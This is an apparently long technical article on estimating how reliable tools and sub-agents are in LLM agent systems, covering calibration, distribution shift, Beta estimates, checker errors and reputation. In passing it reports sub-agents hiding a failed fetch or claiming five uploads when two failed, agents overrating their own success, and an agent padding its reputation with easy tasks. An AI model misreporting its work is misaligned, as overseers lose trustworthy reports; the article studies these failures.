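# Learning how reliable tools and sub-agents are when conditions change

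## Reliability models and the shifts that make them wrong

AI systems built around a large language model, a program trained on text to produce text, often hand parts of a job to tools and sub-agents. They send queries to a search engine, run code, or have a second language model read documents and report back. Each of these helpers is sometimes wrong. A reliability model is any rule that estimates how often a helper is right, from a count of past successes to a trained neural network. The estimates are based on past calls, so they can be wrong when the requests or the helper changes.

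Suppose a user asks an AI agent whether Chile's economy grew faster than Peru's over the past decade. The agent searches the web for official figures, runs a short program to compare the averages, and passes a long central bank report to another agent, which reads it and returns a paragraph. The search engine and the code executor are tools. The agent that reads the report is a sub-agent, an AI agent that receives part of a task from another agent and reports back. The orchestrator is the language model that decides what to call and what to do with the results. "Component" here means either a tool or a sub-agent. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) describes the same arrangement, in which a lead agent spawns and manages specialised sub-agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes the company's own research product, in which a lead agent creates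 several search agents that work in parallel.

An orchestrator often sees little of how a component reached its result. In *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026), sub-agents looked up facts such as growth rates and publication years and returned only their final answers. One sub-agent could not open a World Bank page because the site blocked automated visitors. It did not report the failure, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that were blocked in the same way. In another run, a sub-agent correctly dated a novel to 2016, but the orchestrator rejected the answer because it had concluded that the book came out in 2022. A decent estimate of how often the sub-agent is right on such requests would have helped in both cases.

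Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the orchestrating layer should keep its reliability estimates as explicit probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in, while the language models remain black boxes. They concede that workflows steered by prompts alone do well when tasks are short and mistakes are easy to correct.

### Reliability on a request and overall

Write x for a request and j for a component. The reliability of j on x is

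r_j(x) = P(output of j is correct | x).

In practice x stands for a kind of request, say "growth rate of a named country in a named year", and r_j(x) is the share of such requests that the component gets right. Overall reliability is the average over the requests that arrive:

R_j = Σ_x p(x) · r_j(x),

where p(x) is the share of requests of kind x. The overall figure therefore describes a component together with a stream of requests. Change the stream and the figure changes, even if nobody touches the component.

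Estimates of r_j come from graded calls, which are past calls whose output a checker has marked correct or incorrect. The checker may be an answer key, a test suite, a person or another model. The estimate depends on which output the checker marks. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) discusses an older experiment in which GPT-4 planned how to rearrange blocks and a rule-based validator checked the plans. Of 100 first attempts, 40 were valid, and this rose to 88 after the validator sent faulty plans back for revision. The planner's own reliability is therefore 40%, since the 88% also reflects the validator's help. Samani and Atkeson advise recording each output before any other component acts on it.

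### Calibration and ranking

A reliability model assigns each output a probability c of being correct. The model is calibrated if outputs rated 80% are correct 80% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability it assigns: P(correct | c = p) = p. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), for which a perfect score is zero. To compute it, one sorts outputs into bins by assigned probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average assigned probability and the share correct, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of outputs. The result depends on the number of bins and their edges, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) warns that this choice can change which of two methods looks better.

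The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average of (c − y)², where c is the predicted probability that an output is correct and y is 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Lower is better. The score penalizes both wrong probabilities and a failure to tell easy cases from hard ones. AUROC measures only ordering. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with 1 for perfect ordering and 0.5 for guessing.

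Suppose a search tool has returned ten answers, five correct and five wrong. We can compare three reliability models on these answers, with a separate bin for each distinct value a model states.

| Reliability model | Stated for the correct answers | Stated for the wrong answers | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.455 | 0.405 |
| Constant | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
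| Overconfident, then recalibrated | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The overconfident model ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, but an orchestrator that trusted its confidence scores would still accept five wrong answers at 90% confidence. The constant model has a better Brier score and perfect calibration, but it doesn't help the orchestrator decide which answers to check.

Both faults occur in practice, often together. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had language models estimate how likely code changes written by the same model were to solve 100 software problems. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 77%, but only 22% of its changes worked. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, while 35% of its changes worked, and its ECE was 0.42. Platt scaling, which refits the estimates to the outcomes with an S-shaped curve, reduced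 that ECE to 0.01. But Platt scaling keeps the estimates in the same order, so their AUROC stayed at 0.58, and the refitted estimates give little more information than the overall success rate of about a third.

*LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026) shows the trade-off even more clearly. A language model gave a confidence of 0.937 for every patient in a clinical dataset and was right on 68.3% of them. A simple logistic regression trained to correct those figures reached a calibration error (ECE) of 0.043 and an AUROC of 0.551. A tree-based model had nearly twice the ECE, 0.080, but its AUROC of 0.710 makes it better for choosing which patients a doctor should look at again. That AUROC is also roughly typical of language models' confidence on factual questions, where published values cluster between 0.70 and 0.85, according to the review in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition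 is a Way Forward* (2026). Accuracy does not guarantee good probabilities either, since the most accurate of the 15 models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026) was not the best calibrated.

### Input shift, component change and a changed standard

Distribution shift is any difference between the conditions in which someone learned an estimate and those in which they use it. Suppose the agent's search tool receives simple requests ("population of Peru in 2020") and ambiguous ones ("growth rate of Georgia", which may mean the country or the American state). It is right on 95% of the simple requests and 60% of the ambiguous ones. The developers test it on a set with nine simple requests to every ambiguous one:

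0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%.

Real users turn out to send the two kinds of request equally often, so overall reliability is 77.5%. This is input shift, in which the mix of requests changes but reliability on each kind stays the same. Later the vendor updates the tool, and its reliability on ambiguous requests falls to 40%. This component change lowers overall reliability to 67.5%.

We can compare two reliability models across these events. One predicts the tested average, 91.5%, for every output. The other predicts 95% or 60%, depending on the output's kind.

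| Situation | Mix, simple/ambiguous | Right on each kind | Overall | ECE, single rate | ECE, by kind | AUROC, by kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 90/10 | 95% / 60% | 91.5% | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| In use | 50/50 | 95% / 60% | 77.5% | 0.14 | 0 | 0.75 |
| After the update | 50/50 | 95% / 40% | 67.5% | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.81 |

In this example, estimating reliability separately for each kind protects completely against input shift but not at all against component change. After the update, the model overrates half of the outputs by 20 points. The update makes the tool worse, yet the model's AUROC rises from 0.75 to 0.81 because the difference in reliability between the two kinds has widened. A team that monitored only AUROC would think things had improved.

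Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, encountered the single-rate error with real data. The task was to predict from the facts of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. The language model Claude Opus 4.8, used directly, had an AUROC of 0.830 and an ECE of 0.158. Saka then combined the model's judgements of separate facts with a formula that starts from the share of violations in the training cases, 89.8%, and applied the formula to a sample in which the share was 50%. The AUROC fell only slightly, to 0.816, while the ECE rose to 0.457. Applying an old base rate to a new mix of cases harms calibration in the same way when the predictions are about tool outputs rather than court rulings.

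Input shift can also change which component is the better choice. Stojanovska and colleagues found that an orchestrator with sub-agents and a single agent with direct web search both had an accuracy of 0.77 on facts from before the models' training data ended. On newer facts, the single agent scored 0.75 and the orchestrator with sub-agents scored 0.66, a difference that tests on older facts alone would not have revealed. Overall measures of ranking can hide similar variation between subjects. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) reports one model whose confidence has an AUROC of .712 overall, but .889 on applied subjects and .485, no better than guessing, on natural science.

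A reliability model that reads each request can lower its predictions for harder ones, though perhaps not by enough. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three language models to predict their own success on command-line tasks. All three predicted less success on the harder of two benchmarks, but their predictions fell by less than their success rates did. Their overconfidence, already 13 to 38 points on the easier benchmark, therefore grew slightly, by 2 to 3 points.

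Reliability can also fall when the requests and the tool stay the same but the standard of correctness changes. For example, a stored answer about who holds an office becomes wrong after an election replaces that person. Measured reliability can also shift when the checker changes. In the block-planning experiment, GPT-4 also judged 100 plans, 55 of which were valid. It rejected one valid plan and accepted 38 of the 45 invalid ones. A team that replaced the rule-based validator with this judge would see measured reliability rise from 55% to 92% on the same plans.

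Human graders' standards can also change. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes "criteria drift", in which people grading language-model outputs added criteria when they met new kinds of bad output and reinterpreted old ones. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), researchers tuned an automatic evaluator to scientists' ratings of research ideas from one round and used it to pick ideas for the next. The apparent gains vanished once they corrected for drift in the ratings, although the relative weight scientists gave to qualities such as originality had stayed much the same. A changed standard and component change both alter r_j(x), so the formula doesn't distinguish them, but they need different remedies. Going back to the old version of the tool undoes a bad update but doesn't address a changed standard.

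The overall rate is not enough to distinguish these cases. The 67.5% in the example would also result if no update had happened and 79% of requests were ambiguous, or if the mix had stayed at 90/10 and reliability on simple requests had dropped to 68%. Changes can also cancel out. If the mix were 50/50 and an update had raised reliability on ambiguous requests to 88%, the overall rate would be 91.5%, the same as in the tests.

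Grades for each kind of request help a good deal, but dividing a loss between the change in mix and the tool update still requires a convention, because the split depends on which change is counted first. The tool lost 24 points between the tests and the final state. Counting the mix first attributes 14 points to the mix and 10 to the update, while counting the update first attributes 22 to the mix and 2 to the update. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) instead compares old and new performance on a shared mix, which gives most weight to requests that are common in both periods. Each kind of request gets a weight proportional to p·q/(p + q), where p and q are its old and new shares. Here the shared mix is 79% simple and 21% ambiguous. Of the 24 points, 3.7 come from moving from the test mix to the shared mix, 4.1 from the update measured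 on the shared mix, and 16.2 from moving to the mix in use. Other shared mixes would give other splits, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. The split matters because reweighting old graded calls may be enough where the mix is responsible, but a changed relation between request and outcome may require new graded calls.

Any diagnosis also depends on which features of the requests someone chose to record. If half the ambiguous requests in the tests were mildly ambiguous, with 80% handled correctly, and half were severely ambiguous, with 40% handled correctly, the average would be 60%. If users then send only severely ambiguous requests, reliability on "ambiguous" requests falls to 40% without any update to the component. This is input shift if the records distinguish mild from severe ambiguity, but it looks like component change if they only label requests as ambiguous.

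### What ungraded calls leave open

Grading takes money or time, while logs of requests and outputs accumulate for free. However, reliability cannot be estimated from ungraded logs without further assumptions.

A hypothetical log records every output from 1,000 calls, half simple and half ambiguous, but no grades. When asked for the "growth rate of Georgia", the tool always returns the figure for the country. In one case, most users who write such requests mean the country, and 300 of the 500 ambiguous answers are correct. In another, more of them mean the American state, and 200 are correct. The log is the same word for word in both cases, so no method that reads only the log and the old graded calls can estimate 60% accuracy on the ambiguous calls in one case and 40% in the other.

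*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for classifiers, old labelled data and new unlabelled inputs determine accuracy on the new inputs only if an assumption about the shift narrows the possible relations between input and right answer to one. Every method of estimating accuracy from unlabelled data therefore relies on such an assumption, stated or not.

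For the search tool, two common assumptions about what changed give very different reliability estimates from the same evidence. The first is covariate shift, the statistical name for what is here called input shift, under which reliability on each kind of request stays the same. If the share of ambiguous requests rises from 10% to 30%, overall reliability is then 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 60% = 84.5%. The second is label shift, which *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* (Tasche, 2026) defines alongside covariate shift. Applied to grades, label shift means that the mix of requests stays the same within the correct outputs and within the incorrect outputs, and only the proportion between the two groups changes. In the tests, ambiguous requests made up 6.6% of the correct outputs and 47.1% of the incorrect ones, so for them to reach 30% of all requests, the correct share must have dropped to 42.1%.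 Garg and colleagues give an example of this type with two overlapping bell curves, in which the two assumptions imply different error rates for every possible classifier.

Label shift suits medical diagnosis because illnesses cause symptoms. It is harder to justify for a search tool, and most people would bet on 84.5%, but they would be relying on knowledge of how the tool works, which is not in the log. Ungraded data can sometimes refute an assumption. Under label shift, ambiguous requests could never exceed 47.1% of the total, so a 50/50 mix would rule out label shift. Passing such a test does not prove the rival assumption true.

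More unlabelled inputs do not help, because they only measure the mix of inputs more precisely. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same result in a related problem, even with unlimited unlabelled inputs. The assumption that some stable rule links requests to outcomes can also be too weak. In one case from *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024), the old labels fit two rules that use different features, and the new inputs do not determine which rule to follow. If a tool's past failures all came on requests that were both long and ambiguous, the same problem arises when it starts receiving long, clear requests.

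These are worst-case results, and many real shifts are milder. Garg and colleagues' method, which uses a classifier's confidence on unlabelled inputs, estimated accuracy two to four times more precisely than earlier methods across a range of image and text datasets, though they add that it must fail on some shifts. A modest number of grades can distinguish the two worlds, which logs alone cannot do. Among 50 graded ambiguous calls, the expected number correct is about 30 in the first world and 20 in the second, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 in either.

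## Estimating a success rate from graded calls

The simplest reliability model is a count of graded calls. If a search tool was right on 18 of 20 graded calls, the obvious estimate is 90%, but with only 20 calls that figure could be far off by chance. Statisticians usually treat the tool's reliability θ as an unknown number between 0 and 1, keep a probability distribution over it, and update that distribution as grades come in.

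### Counting successes and failures

The usual distribution for this purpose is the Beta distribution, which has two positive parameters, a and b. They act like a successes and b failures seen in advance, so the starting distribution, or prior, has mean a/(a + b). After s correct outputs in n graded calls, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + s, b + n − s), with mean

(a + s) / (a + b + n).

With a Beta(1, 1) prior, which makes every value of θ equally likely, 18 correct outputs in 20 calls give an estimated success rate of 19/22, or 86%. The middle 95% of the resulting distribution runs from 70% to 97%.

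*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends this interval for small tests of language models. The textbook interval, based on the central limit theorem (CLT), extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rate, which here gives 77% to 103%. If all 20 outputs had been correct, it would have shrunk to a single point at 100%, while the Beta interval would still have reached down to 84%. The paper shows both faults on a real tool-use benchmark with 20 questions. In its simulations, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions.

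The Beta calculation assumes that the graded calls are independent and come from the same stream as future calls. Twenty questions about one badly scanned report are not independent, because a sub-agent that misreads the scan will probably get most of them wrong. They provide much less information about its success rate than 20 questions about 20 reports.

Reliably telling a tool that succeeds 95% of the time from one that succeeds 90% of the time takes hundreds of graded calls. In 100 calls the better tool produces about 5 errors and the worse one about 10, with standard deviations of roughly 2 and 3, so the counts often overlap. If 95% of the graded outputs are correct, the Beta interval runs from 76% to 99% after 20 calls, from 89% to 98% after 100, and from 93% to 97% after 500. A team that wants an 80% chance of showing that a 95% tool beats a fixed standard of 90%, at the usual 5% significance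 level, needs about 240 graded calls. Comparing a 95% tool with a 90% tool takes about 435 calls on each, because both rates are uncertain. Running both on the same requests lowers that number if they tend to fail on the same ones.

The prior has more influence when there are fewer grades. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (Ergun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) predicts how often an AI system will succeed on a benchmark from at most 31 graded outcomes. Its prior counts as two observations, so the estimate after s successes in n grades is (2m + s)/(2 + n), where m is an average success rate taken from public records of other evaluations. Across 79 pairs of system and benchmark, the Brier score fell from 0.253 with no grades to 0.174 with 31. A prior that counted as 32 observations adjusted more slowly to the grades and reached only 0.192. The public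 records mattered little, since replacing m with 0.5 gave slightly better scores on average. For 46 of the 79 pairs, though, the predictor had too few records of the same model and had to use a general average.

### Pooling when each record is short

Few teams have 240 grades for every kind of request and every component. When records are short, a team can improve its estimates by also using data from similar components or similar requests. Partial pooling does this by estimating each rate separately but pulling it toward the group's average, more strongly when the record is short. Combining all the records into one estimate would ignore real differences, while estimating each rate using only its own record would leave some estimates based on two or three calls. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends partial pooling for tests of language models, particularly when some items have far more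 responses than others.

The estimate uses the Beta formula with a prior taken from the group. If m is the group's average rate and κ is the number of observations the prior counts as, the estimate after s correct calls out of n is (κm + s)/(κ + n). Suppose a search tool is right 85% of the time across all kinds of request, and κ is 10. If it has three graded calls on inflation questions, all correct, its estimated rate for those questions is (8.5 + 3)/13, or 88%, instead of 100%. With 270 correct out of 300, the estimate would be 89.8%, almost the same as the raw 90%.

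The weight κ should reflect how much the true rates differ within the group. A Beta prior with mean m and weight κ gives the rates a variance of m(1 − m)/(κ + 1). If the rates in a group average 85% and have a standard deviation of 5 points, κ is 50. If the standard deviation is 20 points, κ is about 2. This probably explains why a weight of two did best for Ergun and colleagues, whose systems and benchmarks had little in common.

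Groups can also sit inside larger groups. *EvoSteer* (2026), which presents a system that learns how to organise agents, pulls the rate for a task toward the rate for its category, and the category's rate toward the overall rate. The first pull has the weight of half an observation and the second has the weight of two, so local results soon outweigh both.

Pooling helps most when an orchestrator needs a whole run of calls to succeed. After five successes in five trials, the raw rate is 100%, which implies that 60 further calls are certain to succeed. Under the Beta(6, 1) distribution, the chance of 60 successes in a row is 6/66, or 9%. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, fitted a shared distribution of success rates to five trials per task and extrapolated to 60. On a set of 3,600 science questions, this reduced the average error of two measures of repeated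 success from 13.7 percentage points with raw rates to 1.4. On mathematics sets with 30 to 53 tasks, where the shared distribution is harder to estimate, errors fell by a little more than half. Raw counts were more accurate on those smaller sets when the run was no longer than the number of trials, so pooling is mainly useful for predicting longer runs.

Pooling can also make an estimate less accurate. If a tool fails on nearly every question about Georgia but does well on most other countries in its group, the estimate for Georgia will be too high until enough failures on Georgia accumulate.

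### What to record

Some language-model agents already keep Beta counts. The agent in *Learning Hierarchical Procedural Memory for LLM Agents* (2025) keeps them for each stored procedure, and falls back on the model's own reasoning when no procedure looks good enough. *Bench2Robust* (2026) keeps them for each combination of tool and error type in a simulated shop. It counts how often the whole task still succeeded after the error, so its counts depend on both the tool and the agent's ability to recover. Its estimates for switching from one tool to another rest on only 6 to 20 cases each, and *Bench2Robust* warns that they don't show whether the switch caused what followed.

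The block-planning experiment raises the same problem, because a log of only the final plans would show the whole loop's 88% success rate but not the planner's own 40%. GPT-4's errors as a checker need to be counted separately for valid and invalid plans, because it accepted 84% of the 45 invalid plans but rejected only 2% of the valid ones. Its overall accuracy of 61% doesn't show that nearly all its errors were acceptances of invalid plans.

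Even the 84% depends on how the experiment collected the plans. In the original study, *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), GPT-4 judged its own plans in a loop that stopped when it accepted one or after 15 rounds. The 45 invalid plans are the ones left at the end of that loop, so a wrong plan had up to 15 chances to get through. A later test, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), found that GPT-4 accepted 64 of 345 invalid plans, or 19%. At that rate, a checker that sees 15 invalid plans has a 96% chance of accepting at least one, if the attempts are independent. The same test found that GPT-4 rejected 100 of 103 valid plans when the puzzles were disguised. A checker's error rates therefore need to be measured on the kind of output, and at the point in the process, where the orchestrator will use it.

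The status a tool returns is another poor substitute for a grade. Command-line programs return a code, with 0 meaning success. In *RECEIPT*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 156 commands that normally ask a question before acting, with the input closed so that nobody could answer. Eighteen (11.5%) returned 0 without doing what was requested, including a command to delete files that left them in place. A log of status codes would count all 18 as successes. Seven of the eight agent programs in the study close the input this way when no terminal is attached.

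Tools that retrieve data can also fail without warning. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) confirmed 91 such cases across 15 scientific tools, in which a call appeared to work but returned incomplete or altered information. For example, an interface may return the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent then treats them as the full set. Most of the failures arose in the interface to the database (52) or in the wrapper code around it (25). Both studies looked for calls likely to fail, so their figures do not estimate how often ordinary calls fail.

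A call that succeeded can also look like a failure. If a payment goes through but the confirmation is lost, the agent sees a timeout and may pay again. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, propose checking the system's state after an unclear response, with "true", "false" and "unknown" as the possible results. The check must cover everything the call was supposed to do, because an invoice can exist in a database with its amount missing. Sub-agents can also misreport a status that the tool gave correctly. In one example from *HINTBench* (2026), an agent reports five uploaded files after the tool has returned three successes and two failures.

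Unknown results should be counted separately. With 80 confirmed successes, 10 confirmed failures and 10 unknowns, dropping the unknowns gives a success rate of 89%, but the true share of successes among the 100 calls could be anything from 80% to 90%.

A usable record of a call includes the request and its kind, the component and its version, the unmodified output, the reported status, the confirmed state, the grade, and the checker and its version. It should also include why someone checked the call, because a team that checks only suspicious outputs will underestimate the tool's success rate.

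### Correcting for a checker's errors

When the checker is itself a language model, its pass rate is a biased estimate of reliability. Let q₁ be the share of correct outputs that the checker passes and q₀ the share of incorrect outputs that it rejects. If the component's true reliability is θ, the share of outputs that pass is

p = θ · q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

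Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models. If a checker passes 90% of correct outputs, rejects 70% of incorrect ones, and passes 78% of a tool's outputs overall, the tool's reliability is (0.78 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60, or 80%. If the tool's reliability then falls 30 points to 50%, the pass rate falls only 18 points, to 60%, because the checker multiplies every change in reliability by q₀ + q₁ − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 0.60 here.

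The correction reverses that shrinkage, but it also magnifies sampling error. GPT-4 as a plan checker has a J of only 0.14, so a one-point change in the pass rate changes the estimated reliability by about seven points. A pass rate of 92% would imply that 55% of the plans were valid, while 90% would imply 40%. With 100 plans, chance alone moves the pass rate by two or three points.

People also have to grade some outputs to estimate q₀ and q₁, which adds further error. In the example with 80% reliability, using 200 human grades to measure the checker leaves the corrected estimate uncertain by about 8 points either way, however many outputs the checker then grades. Using those 200 grades to estimate the tool's reliability directly reduces the uncertainty to about 5.5 points. Lee and colleagues calculate that a checker equally accurate on correct and incorrect outputs must be right at least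 85% of the time to be worth using for this purpose, and more often when the component's reliability is far from 50%. None of the seven models they tested on people's preferences between chatbot answers met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

The corrected estimate remains unbiased if the tool gets better or worse, as long as the checker's two error rates stay the same. Lee and colleagues show that several rival corrections lack this property, including the one used in prediction-powered inference, a popular way of combining a few human labels with many automatic ones. The assumption that the error rates stay the same is a form of label shift, with the checker's verdict in place of the request.

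The assumption often fails when a team reuses one checker's error rates for several components. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured how well Mistral Large graded other models' answers to biology questions. Its J was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers and 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's. Reusing one set of error rates for both models can make the worse one appear better with high confidence. In Fiedler's simulations, a difference of 0.3 in J made the corrected comparison worse than the uncorrected one.

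A success rate is also hard to estimate when the checker misses most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language model that monitored a commercial agent and recognised about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. If such a monitor catches 20% of individual failures and never raises a false alarm, a component that fails on 10% of calls still has a 13% chance of producing no alarms in 100 calls. Zero reported failures would therefore be very weak evidence that the component is reliable.

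### Estimating reliability without an answer key

When nobody has graded the outputs but several checkers have judged the same ones, the checkers' agreements and disagreements give some information about which checkers are accurate. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979. It gives each checker its own error rates and assumes that the checkers' errors are independent once we know whether an output is correct. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies it to panels of language models.

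For example, suppose each checker is equally accurate on correct and incorrect outputs. Two checkers with accuracies a₁ and a₂ agree with probability a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). If we write e = 2a − 1 for a checker's advantage over guessing, twice the agreement rate minus one equals e₁e₂. Suppose checkers A and B agree on 74% of outputs, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The three products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the one that doesn't gives e_A² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. So e_A is 0.8 and A is 90% accurate. The same calculation, which uses no grades, gives 80% for B and 70% for C.

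The full method allows different error rates on correct and incorrect outputs, and finds them by iteration:

1. For each output, set the probability that it is correct to the share of checkers that passed it.
2. Treating those probabilities as fractional grades, estimate the overall share of correct outputs and each checker's q₁ and q₀. An output with a probability of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a correct output and 0.3 of an incorrect one.
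3. Use Bayes' rule to recompute each output's probability. Start from the overall share of correct outputs, then multiply in q₁ for every checker that passed the output and 1 − q₁ for every checker that rejected it. Do the same for the possibility that the output is incorrect, with 1 − q₀ for a pass and q₀ for a rejection, and rescale so that the two results sum to one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

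A checker that often disagrees with the others gets a low estimated accuracy and little influence. The same procedure works for components that answer the same requests, if their answers are treated as the votes. We cannot tell from the data alone whether the checkers are mostly right or mostly wrong, because swapping "correct" and "incorrect" throughout would fit the data equally well. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* resolves this by choosing the version that agrees with the majority.

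Shared errors are a more serious problem. Suppose A is still 90% accurate, while B and C are two copies of one model with 70% accuracy. A agrees with each copy 66% of the time, and the copies always agree with each other. The calculation above then gives an estimated accuracy of 100% for the copies and only 66% for A. A is rated lowest, despite being the most accurate, because the method treats the copies' agreement as independent confirmation.

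Different language models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random choice among the wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. If that trend has continued, today's models make more similar errors than these did. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which used a newer set of questions, failing models chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

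Language models' errors also overlap on tasks other than multiple-choice questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three language models' forecasts on 568 questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine language-model judges provided about as much information as two independent judges. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) attributes the overlap to shared training data, similar architectures and reused prompts.

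Shared errors also affect results when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied the key, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. The overstatement was greater for models from the same company as the one that supplied the key.

One response is to model the dependence between checkers explicitly, as the Ising-model paper does. This may have limited benefit, since *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that established ways of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap to an independent panel, even with access to the right answers. Another response is to obtain some real grades. Samani and Atkeson advise measuring each model's errors against a reference on common inputs before relying on agreement between models. When only a few such grades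 are available, *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) favours using them to measure every judge's errors rather than to pick a smaller panel. Even 50 graded outputs would expose the two copies in the example, since a checker that is right 70% of the time would be wrong on about 15 of them.

### Reports from other users

An orchestrator that has never called a component may still learn from others that have. Researchers on online markets and multi-agent systems worked on this problem long before language models. In the Beta Reputation System, which Jøsang and Ismail proposed in 2002, users report their good and bad outcomes. If the reports total r good and s bad outcomes, the component's reputation is (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), the Beta estimate with a uniform prior. The system can also give less weight to old outcomes and to reports from users with poor reputations.

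Simply adding reports together lets one prolific or dishonest reporter outweigh everyone else. Suppose an orchestrator has called a sub-agent five times and got three correct results, and another user reports 95 correct results in 100 calls. Adding the two records gives an estimated success rate of 93%, compared with 57% from the orchestrator's own experience.

Teacy, Patel, Jennings and Luck addressed this in 2006 with TRAVOS, which discounts reports from sources that have been inaccurate. TRAVOS relies on the orchestrator's direct experience when there is enough of it, and otherwise uses reports from others. For each reporter, it finds earlier occasions when that reporter gave a similar rating, and compares the rating with what the orchestrator then experienced. From this it calculates the probability ρ that the current report is accurate. It then moves the mean and standard deviation of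 the reported distribution toward those of the uniform distribution, matching them if ρ is 0 and leaving the report unchanged if ρ is 1.

With ρ at 0.5, the report of 95 successes in 100 shrinks to the equivalent of about four successes and one failure, and the combined estimate becomes 67%. TRAVOS also discounts honest reports that don't match the orchestrator's experience. For example, a user who sends a sub-agent only simple requests will honestly report a higher success rate than an orchestrator with ambiguous requests will see. TRAVOS can discount reports only after the orchestrator has enough experience of its own to compare with them, so it gives little protection against a new reporter or one that starts lying after a long honest record.

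In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) apply these ideas to markets where AI agents hire one another. They distinguish reputation, an agent's public and verifiable history, from trust, a private threshold that each delegator sets for the task. A translation agent with a 95% success rate might be good enough for restaurant menus but not for contracts. They also point out that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. The search tool from the earlier examples, which is right on 60% of ambiguous requests, could advertise a 95% success rate by refusing all of them. They suggest replacing the single score with signed credentials, each limited to one skill or domain, so that a delegator can check the agent's record on the kind of task it wants done.

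## Predicting whether a particular call will be correct

Counting successes for each kind of request works when there are only a few kinds. Users of a search tool may ask about any country, year or statistic in any wording, and most of those combinations will have no graded calls. Developers can instead train a model to estimate r_j(x) from the request, even if nobody has sent that request before.

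The training table has one row per graded call, with the request, the component's name, its output and the grade. The model gives each row a probability c that the output is correct. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average cross-entropy loss,

−[y ln c + (1 − y) ln(1 − c)],

where y is the grade, 1 or 0 as in the Brier score. A wrong output costs 4.6 if the model rated it 99%, and 0.92 if the model rated it 60%. On requests that the tool gets right 60% of the time, predicting 90% every time costs 0.98 on average. Predicting 60% costs 0.67, the lowest value any fixed prediction can reach. The loss therefore pushes the model toward true frequencies, at least on requests like those in the table. A large model can also memorise a small table and become overconfident on everything else, so developers need to measure its calibration on rows they kept out of training.

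An orchestrator can use the request to predict whether a call will be correct, and so decide whether to make it. After the call, it can also use the output to decide whether to accept the result. Suppose the search tool is right on 60% of ambiguous requests. Half of its answers name the place they refer to ("Georgia, United States") and are right 80% of the time, while the other half give only a figure and are right 40% of the time. Before the call, the best estimate is 60% for every ambiguous request. After the call, it is 80% if the answer names the place and 40% if it doesn't. The average is still 60%, but the orchestrator can now check the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

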